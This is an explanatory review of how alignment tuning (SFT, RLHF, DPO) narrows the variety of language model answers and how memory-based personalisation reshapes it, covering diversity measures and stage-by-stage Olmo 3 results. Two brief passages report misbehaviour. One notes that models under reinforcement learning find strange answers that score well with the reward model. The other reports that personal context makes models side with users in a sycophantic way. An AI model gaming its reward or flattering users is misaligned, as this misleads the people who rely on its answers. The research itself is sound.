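# How alignment tuning changes the variety and personalisation of language model responses

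## How assistants are trained and then fitted to a user

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained first on a very large body of text and then on examples and judgements of good answers. The second stage turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it also tends to make the answers to any one prompt more alike. Many assistants now also keep information about each user, which they use to tailor their answers to that person.

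### One prompt, many answers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe text generation as a chain of small decisions. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (32,000 of them in LLaMA, a model family from Meta). The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

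P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

So a prompt has a distribution of answers, and what the user sees is one draw from it.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and only three answers are possible, each a single token: apple with probability 60%, banana with 30% and cherry with 10%. At temperature 1 the software draws with exactly those chances. At any other temperature T it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With T = 0.5 the chances become 78%, 20% and 2%; with T = 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, every draw gives apple. (For longer answers the same operation happens at every token, so the effect on whole answers is less tidy.)

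Temperature only rescales the probabilities that the model learned in training. If training had given apple a probability of 98% and the other two 1.5% and 0.5%, the model would still produce apple about 84% of the time at a temperature of 2.

### What tuning is meant to remove

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet tuned to act as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a tuned one. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Users would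 probably not miss the variety that was lost in this case.

Pretraining trains a model to match text that people wrote, including falsehoods and abuse. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the model learns the statistics of language while the user wants it to carry out a task. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

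Alignment tuning is the training after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions and give preferred answers; many papers call the whole stage post-training. Some narrowing of responses is therefore intended, but it becomes a problem because developers apply the same procedure to prompts with one right answer and to prompts with many good ones. The second kind is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts used for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work starts from. One of the paper's example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

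### The stages of alignment tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of prompts paired with answers that somebody considers good. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote such answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. This stage teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. It can also teach refusal. Of the roughly 939,000 SFT prompts in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), about 111,000 concern safety or requests that the model should turn down. Because SFT trains the model only to imitate good answers, it provides no information about how much worse other answers would be.

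Judgements fill that gap, and people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They then fitted a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

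P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The chance that a judge prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 88% when A's is higher by 2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula does not take into account who preferred which response. If 60% of judgements favour A, the best fit is a lead of about 0.4, whether every judge was slightly unsure or two camps firmly disagreed. This matters because the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

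Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the judges. The model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was fitted to, and a model under enough pressure will find strange answers that score well. The training objective therefore subtracts a charge:

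average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference is normally the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(tuned probability / reference probability) over the answers the tuned model gives. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. In the fruit example, moving from 60/30/10 to 98/1.5/0.5 gives a KL of 0.42. The move improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β times the KL, which is 0.042 when β is 0.1 and 0.42 when β is 1. This KL penalty is the developer's main control over how far the tuned model may drift. Rafailov and colleagues also credit it with preserving variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers, though the exact solution of the objective, given later, shows that this protection is limited.

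The procedure removed much of the behaviour it targeted in InstructGPT. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. However, it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and it sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

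Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn the objective around and write the reward in terms of the tuned model itself, as β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss for each pair, with W the preferred answer, L the other one, π the model in training and π₀ the reference:

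loss = −log σ( β log[π(W)/π₀(W)] − β log[π(L)/π₀(L)] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of W relative to L, most strongly for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. The mathematical equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges correctly. In practice, DPO often runs on a fixed collection of pairs, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) points out that a model may then be learning from answers it would hardly ever produce. Lambert thinks that reinforcement learning still outperforms the simpler methods, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. Here, "preference optimisation" refers to both RLHF and DPO.

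For some prompts, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues added a training stage for these prompts, which they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Suitable prompts include mathematics problems with known solutions and instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The published scores for their 8-billion-parameter model give a rough idea of what each training stage contributes.

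| Tülu 3 8B, score in % | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers that an automatic judge prefers to a rival model's | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference optimisation produced nearly all the gain in chat, which fits Lambert's description of it as largely a matter of style and of preferences too subtle to specify. It also raised the mathematics score, so the stages' effects overlap. The safety score was highest after SFT and fell at each later stage.

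More recent recipes keep these components but add more stages and rounds of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) apply SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, and extend the last stage from mathematics to code and general chat. They also publish the model as it stood after every stage, so other researchers can measure where in training a change occurred. Lambert reports that by 2026 the leading commercial models go through many rounds whose full details their developers do not release, and that several laboratories train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Song describes a shift from people to language models as the source of preference judgements. The preferred answers used to train a current model may therefore well have been chosen by another model. Song also lists known biases of such judges, including a bias towards longer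 answers and towards answers from their own model family.

### Fitting the tuned model to one person

Up to this point, all users share one model. Personalisation means changing its answers based on information about each user, so the relevant distribution becomes P(answer | prompt, user).

The simplest way to fit an assistant to a user is to put information about the user into the text that the model reads. A system prompt, text placed ahead of the conversation, can hold the user's own instructions or a description of the user. Stored memories work similarly, except that software selects them afresh for each question. In the test pipeline from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a router first determines whether a question calls for memory. If it does, the system finds the three past conversations closest in meaning to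 the question and places them before it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have some form of persistent memory. A value profile is a stored description of one user's values, in words or as numbers, that the model's answers depend on.

The alternative is to give each user their own parameters. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the shared model unchanged and stores each user's history as a small table of numbers. A network common to all users converts the table into a "soft prompt" adapted to the current question. The soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that the model processes as if they were words. This representation is compact, but users cannot read and correct it directly, as they could a sentence.

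The same model, with the same memories of a user, can be instructed to rely on those memories to different degrees. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives sample instructions that range from an ordinary setting to an aggressive one. Under the ordinary setting, the model should use memories where they help and not force in unrelated ones. Under the aggressive setting, it should always look for connections to the user's life, and may omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and including it would actively mislead.

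What the information is allowed to change matters more, though. Adapting style leaves the answer's content unchanged. In Lambert's example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day, a blunt reply and a warm one can both recommend practice and rest. Adapting to needs changes the content because the user's circumstances change which answer is correct or useful, as when somebody with a nut allergy asks for a recipe. Adapting to values changes which considerations the answer gives weight to, on questions that the facts do not settle. For example, two users with the same facts might reasonably want different advice about whether to move an ailing parent into care.

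The same memory can serve all of these. "The user is vegetarian" describes a need when the question is about dinner. When the question is about farming subsidies, it is uncertain evidence of a value, since people give up meat for their health as well as for the animals. Most research has dealt with the less contentious kinds. According to *PRIME* (2025), work on personalisation has tended to overlook the user's latent stance. Where the facts settle a question, leaning towards the user's view becomes sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts or merits do not warrant.

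There is already some evidence that personalisation can make responses worse. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with and without a user profile and retrieved memories, and found that the personal context made the models bring up irrelevant personal details, leave out useful options and side with the user more often. The memories were synthetic and deliberately included conversations that were close to the question's topic but did not help to answer it. This made the test hard, so the results do not show how often these problems occur in everyday use.

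This raises three questions. How does the variety of a model's answers change when developers tune it for everyone, and then when they fit it to one person? How can a system learn what a user values, and how could anyone check that it has learned those values correctly? If it has, do answers adapted to them strengthen the user's existing biases?

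## What counts as variety in a model's responses

Researchers use "diversity" for several properties of a set of answers, and a change in training can raise one while lowering another. Here, response diversity means how much the answers to one prompt differ in wording, meaning or stance.

### Wording, meaning and stance

Suppose a model gives two answers to the question of whether a town should close its main street to cars.

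| Two answers | Wording | Meaning | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it would be safer." / "I'm in favour, since fewer people would get hurt." | Different | Same | Same |
| "Yes, it would be safer." / "Yes, it would be quieter." | Nearly the same | Different | Same |
| "Yes, it would help the shops." / "No, it would hurt the shops." | Nearly the same | Different | Opposed |

A model that moved from the safety pair in the top row to the safer-or-quieter pair would lose variety of wording and gain variety of meaning. Variety of stance can also increase while variety of meaning decreases, as when a model that used to give four different arguments for closing the street now repeats one argument for and one against.

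Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish form (how to say it) from content (what to say). If someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, the replies "Nothing, really" and "Pretty much everything" differ in content, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ only in form. They observe that form is easy to vary while holding content fixed, but that the reverse is almost impossible. Stance is close to an exception, because a single "not" can reverse it.

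Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions in real models too. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that on story prompts the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored far higher than its base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but far lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Someone who measured only wording would conclude that tuning had made the stories more diverse.

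### Which answers to compare

Variety also depends on which answers are compared. If a model always answers "apple" to "Name a fruit" and "blue" to "Name a colour", its answers vary across prompts but not within either one. If it answers both prompts with "orange" or "peach", half the time each, its answers vary within each prompt but not between them. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, point out that older work mostly took one answer per prompt and measured variety across the whole test set. That method cannot measure whether a person who asks again will get a different answer.

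The same problem affects a comparison in *emb-diversity* (2026) of about 800 essays by people and about 800 by language models on the same topics. The two collections varied almost equally in meaning (0.825 and 0.824), while the human essays varied much more in style (0.348 against 0.089). But each collection covered many topics, which may account for much of the variety in meaning. Two essays by a model on one topic could still be far more alike in meaning than two by people on that topic.

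Models can differ from one another even if each repeats itself. For example, one might always compare time to a river and another might always compare it to a thief. If every model instead alternates between these two comparisons, switching models adds no variety. Researchers disagree about how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and the threshold they choose affects how alike different models appear.

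Finally, a single answer can contain variety. If a model always gives the same reply, and that reply sets out three views of a question, there is no variety across draws, but the user still sees all three views.

### How the main measures work

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. They contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words recur. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use a normalised version:

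score = U / [V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)]

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different items after T random draws from V equally likely ones. Ten draws from a vocabulary of ten give 6.5 different items on average, so a ten-word text with five different words would score 0.77 (5/6.5) instead of 0.5 (5/10). The final score is an average over n from 1 to 5.

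Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers, so it is close to 0 when all the answers mean nearly the same thing. Opposed answers on one topic, such as the two about the shops, may still have similar vectors.

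Entailment classifiers come closer to stance. Given two sentences, such a classifier estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst run it on every pair of answers in both orders, then add 1 for each contradiction and subtract 1 for each entailment. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities:

score = 1 − average over pairs of [P(entailment) − P(contradiction)]

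This score is 0 if all the answers entail one another, about 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. Answers can contradict each other without differing in stance, as when a dog survives in only one of two stories. Because the classifiers learned from single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare longer answers sentence by sentence, pairing them by position. Two answers that make the same points in a different order could therefore look more diverse than they are.

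Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, take from ecology the idea of an effective number, which here is the number of completely dissimilar answers that would be as diverse as the actual set. The calculation starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. Dividing the table by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and sum to one. One large eigenvalue means that the answers mostly share a single direction, while many equal ones mean that they have little in common. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy:

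Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the divided table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the score is exp(0.325), or about 1.38 effective answers. Two identical answers would score 1, and two unrelated answers would score 2.

As variety grows, an effective number such as the Vendi score keeps rising while an average distance levels off. If answers fall into equally common groups with nothing in common, the Vendi score doubles each time the number of groups doubles. The average distance, measured as the chance that two random answers come from different groups, rises only from 0.5 with two groups to 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

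The Vendi score still depends on the choice of similarity function and on how much weight rare answers get. Karouzos and colleagues compute similarity from the same embeddings as their distance measure, and they warn that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a parameter, the order q, that sets the weight of rare answers. It recommends a low order for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. The two answers above count as 1.6 answers at order 0.5, 1.38 at order 1 (the original score) and 1.11 at infinite order.

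### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested measures on sets of answers whose diversity they controlled. Crowdworkers wrote five replies to a Reddit comment, with content as different as possible, then chose one reply and rephrased it five times. A measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. In a separate test, a language model wrote replies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Stasaski and Hearst later ran their classifier on the same data. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

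| Measure, on replies to comments | With temperature | With intended variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Entailment classifier, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct n-grams tracked temperature better than people did, but were much worse at tracking content. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text, so raising it may not restore variety of meaning. The embedding and entailment measures came close to human raters on this task, but human raters beat the best embedding measure by a wider margin on story endings (0.85 against 0.77). The models that wrote the replies and endings were small by current standards, and the texts were short.

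Bad writing is a more serious problem for comparisons between base and tuned models, because base models produce more of it. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity measures on sets of sentences, some of which they had paraphrased, shuffled or made nonsensical. On one large dataset, a common n-gram measure picked the more diverse of two sets about half the time, no better than chance, while the best embedding measures were right in 73–81% of cases. On another dataset, the two kinds of measure did equally well. But all 12 measures gave higher scores on average to the low-quality sets than to the sensible ones. Part of a base model's lead in diversity may therefore come from bad writing, so diversity scores should be reported alongside quality scores.

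The reference in that test was GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. People also find it hard to separate diversity from quality. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant noticed that raters gave varied sets of answers lower diversity scores when the answers were poor, so they told their raters to ignore quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), one method compared less well with its rivals on human ratings of diversity than on the automatic score. The paper suggests that the poor quality of the method's stories lowered the human ratings. Those stories averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality.

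Language models look promising as judges of variety, especially when the instructions specify what kind of difference matters. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people whether each of 105 pairs of answers differed in a way that a user would find meaningful. The correlation with the majority vote was 0.63 for comparisons based on vocabulary, 0.78 for those based on embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for three model judges that knew the type of task. The study had only 15 pairs for each type, so its perfect scores on some types, including advice and opinions, are weak evidence. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) also reports that a model judge and people mostly agreed, but the comparison covered only 18 prompts. A model's judgement can also depend on how the options are presented.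 When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second 87% of the time, so they had it score each set separately.

The automatic measures seem safest for comparing whole methods. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), model judges and embeddings ranked methods for novelty almost identically, but agreed much less about which of ten answers to a prompt was the most novel. The n-gram diversity scores were already near their maximum for sets of answers that a judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could hardly distinguish moderately varied sets from very varied ones.

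### Variety within and between users

The discussion so far has ignored which user receives each answer. When an assistant adapts to its users, the same total variety can reach them in very different ways. With two users and two possible stances on a question, variety can be scored as the chance that two randomly drawn answers take different stances. Total variety is this chance when the answers are drawn from both users' answers pooled together. Within-user variety is the chance when both answers go to the same user, averaged over users. Between-user variety is the total minus the within-user part.

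| What the two users see | Total | Within users | Between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see each stance half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One sees stance A 80% of the time, the other 20% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Each always sees a different stance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both always see the same stance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is the same in three of these cases, although in one of them neither user sees the other stance. Pooling answers from a personalised assistant could therefore show healthy variety even when each user sees only one view. Sampling one prompt repeatedly, with no information about a user, would miss any variety that personalisation adds between people.

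The Vendi score splits in a similar way, by multiplication, when different users' answers have nothing in common. If two users each receive 1.38 effective answers, the population receives 2 × 1.38, or about 2.77. Neither score measures whether a user sees the stance they already held.

### When variety is wanted

More variety is not always better. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) proposes placing all these cases on one scale from homogeneity to heterogeneity and asking which end suits the purpose of the task. Of the four purposes in the paper, factual accuracy and safety favour homogeneity, while usefulness to the user (as in creative work) and fair representation of social groups favour heterogeneity. The proposal is conceptual and the paper includes no experiment, but one can try it on examples.

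A model should always answer 102 to 17 × 6, but it can reach that answer by different methods. Dhingra wants the reasoning to stay consistent as well as the result, whereas Jain and colleagues treat different methods as useful variety. A second method could help a pupil who did not follow the first explanation.

A request for a story belongs near the heterogeneous end, at least for plot, setting and tone. But a reader who asks for the next chapter wants the same characters. Dhingra accepts that, within a conversation, people expect responses to be consistent with their established preferences.

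Usefulness and fair representation are both reasons for variety on a contested moral question, but the scale does not specify where that variety should appear. One answer could set out several positions, repeated answers could each defend a different one, or different users could receive different ones. A person who asks twice whether eating meat is wrong, and hears "yes" and then "no", may reasonably think the model is incoherent. Setting out the positions in one answer avoids that problem, but a measure that only compares answers with one another would not count this as variety.

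The maximum safe dose of a drug should be the same in every answer. Dhingra's medical example, how to manage severe chronic pain, is harder because it has two places on the scale. Facts and doses must be consistent for accuracy and safety, but answers need to include a range of treatments to be useful.

The framework is therefore better at exposing conflicting aims than at ranking prompts by how much variety they need, and Dhingra says that it does not prescribe how to resolve those conflicts. Jain and colleagues provide some of this guidance by specifying what should vary in each of eight types of task, such as creative elements in a story or viewpoints in advice. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for different or diverse responses led models to give about two different answers on average across five attempts. When the instructions named the kind of variety that suited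 the task, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one answer.

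## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

In Olmo 3, alignment tuning removed about two thirds of the base model's variety of meaning. SFT caused most of this loss in the version that reasons before answering, while in the ordinary chat version DPO also caused a large part of it. Earlier studies had suggested that preference optimisation was responsible, but they mostly compared tuned models with one another, so they could not show what SFT had already removed.

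### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the two stages on summarising Reddit posts, a task with many acceptable answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 test posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 and measured how much they differed from one another.

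After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike than after SFT, in both wording and embedding distance. The entailment measure showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because accurate summaries of one post seldom contradict each other. The same pattern appeared in several sizes of OPT, another model family from Meta.

RLHF might also make a model write in one style whatever the subject. Kirk and colleagues tested this by comparing summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. These were also slightly less varied after RLHF. As a control, they used best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-reward summary out of 16 written by the SFT model. On wording and embedding distance, these summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries. Some of the uniform style must therefore come from the way reinforcement learning changes the model, since selecting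 for high reward alone did not produce it.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model's summaries scored higher than the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, a kind of text that was not in the fine-tuning data. Kirk and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off between quality and variety by raising the KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but the summaries became both worse and less varied.

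The finding is best supported for short summaries. In initial measurements on models trained to follow general instructions, the same team saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that the measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, did not work well on longer answers, and RLHF had made the answers even longer.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) also measured diversity after each step of tuning. They measured the variety of a model's next-token predictions separately from that of its full outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. A single diversity score may therefore be misleading about which stage matters most.

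### Simulated populations

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments, which requires the simulated people to differ as real people do. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether they do by measuring conceptual diversity, meaning how much individuals differ in their understanding of something.

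Varied answers alone do not show conceptual diversity. If a hundred people name a colour for the word "obligation" and give many different answers, each person may have a settled association that others do not share, or everyone may be equally unsure and guessing. Asking each person twice separates these cases, because people with settled associations will give the same answer again. This is similar to comparing variety within users with variety between users.

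Murthy and colleagues did this for 199 words, using existing data from people who had picked from 88 colours. Each model gave two colour codes per word for each of 150 simulated individuals. The score for a word is:

score = average over individuals of |difference between own two choices − difference from others' choices| / √2

The differences are distances in a colour space designed to match human perception. If everyone guesses from the same vague association, the two differences are about equal and the score is close to 0. People averaged 15.82, and no model scored that high.

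In the second task, people and language models judged similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The words named either common animals or United States politicians. A statistical model grouped individuals by their pattern of answers and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For people, it averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The probabilities for language models were mostly lower and did not show the same increase from animals to politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment tuning may target political topics more heavily.

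Preference optimisation reduced conceptual diversity on both tasks, although the pair of models built on Google's Gemma was an exception in some settings. Averaged over model families and settings, it lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. The drop in the colour score is small compared with the human average of 15.82. Models without preference optimisation also scored well below people on that task, so this stage cannot account for most of the gap.

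Murthy and colleagues planned to test ten 7-billion-parameter models in pairs, one with preference optimisation and one without. They dropped the only base model because it gave too many unusable answers. Like the summarisation experiment, this one therefore mainly shows how preference optimisation affects a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

The study also shows how random variation can look like diversity. Two people picked at random agreed on the similarity judgements about half the time. The simulated individuals agreed about as often or less, but their disagreements lacked the consistency found between people with different concepts, so the statistical model found little sign of distinct concepts among them. Giving the models unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased the diversity scores more than describing a person for them to imitate did,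 which suggests that much of the added variety was also noise.

### Olmo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues were able to include a base model. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. Where a model reasoned in writing before answering, they removed the reasoning and measured only the final answer.

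The tuned models came from three lines of training. The Think line was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other reasoning models, then with DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same stages with different data, including SFT examples without reasoning text from several OpenAI models. The six RL-Zero models went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

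The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks. The changes are percentages of the base model's value.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi score expresses the variety in a set of answers as an equivalent number of completely different ones. For sixteen answers, the score was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for both Think and Instruct. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

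Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data affects the stage at which variety is lost. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, so it learned to imitate a narrow range of writing. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety until DPO. The breadth of the data may also explain why Kirk and colleagues got a different result in their summarisation experiment. Their SFT summaries were written by people and were probably more varied than the output of two models, which left more variety for preference optimisation to remove.

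However, Think and Instruct are hard to compare directly because Instruct's SFT started from Think after SFT, not from the base model. Variety therefore fell from 100% of the base model's level to 38%, rose to 62% after Instruct's own SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The rise to 62% suggests that broader examples can restore variety to a model that has lost it. But nobody in this study trained the base model directly on Instruct's data, so the 38% in the table doesn't measure what that data would do by itself. It is also possible that DPO narrowed Instruct so easily because the model had been narrow before.

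The amount of variety left when DPO began also matters. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, or about 37%, but only 4 of Think's remaining 38, or about 11%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in an already narrow model the preferred and rejected answers are so similar that DPO can do little to separate them. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which could contribute to the difference.

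These averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 39% of the base model's variety at SFT, regained 21 points at DPO and lost 37 points at reinforcement learning. Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on most tasks, but less on two. A developer who measured only one task could easily attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

The RL-Zero models may have kept some of their variety simply because training changed them so little, so their result may not mean that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. They improved less, answering between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. An automatic judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

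One RL-Zero model does not fit that explanation. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model, yet its answers on that test were slightly more varied than the base model's. The type of reward also seems to matter, since the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while the first model rewarded for working code kept 88%.

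These results come from one model family at one size and one temperature, 0.6, which is lower than the 1.0 that the developers recommend for the base model. The lower temperature is unlikely to have exaggerated the loss by much, because the base model's embedding distance was about 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0. If anything, the base model had more variety to lose than the main results show. Karouzos and colleagues did not run the same check on the tuned models, so the size of the gap at other temperatures is unknown.

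### Turning off the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before each answer, which could itself make the answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply so that the model went straight to the answer. They report that variety did not recover, and conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights.

Their detailed results support this on most tasks but not on summaries.

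| Think, final version | Embedding distance with reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.172 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.408 |
| Stories | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.540 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 |

Turning off Think's reasoning restored most of the missing variety on the Reddit posts, but the summaries became much worse. The share of Think's summaries that an automatic judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on the news articles. The extra variety may therefore come largely from lower-quality summaries.

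Turning off the reasoning also lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Think had not been trained to answer without reasoning, so the test doesn't show how a model trained to answer directly would perform. For most tasks, a user who switched the reasoning off would gain little variety and lose a good deal of quality.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

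A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong, but that variety isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If variety falls nearly as much among the correct answers as among all answers, most of the loss is real narrowing.

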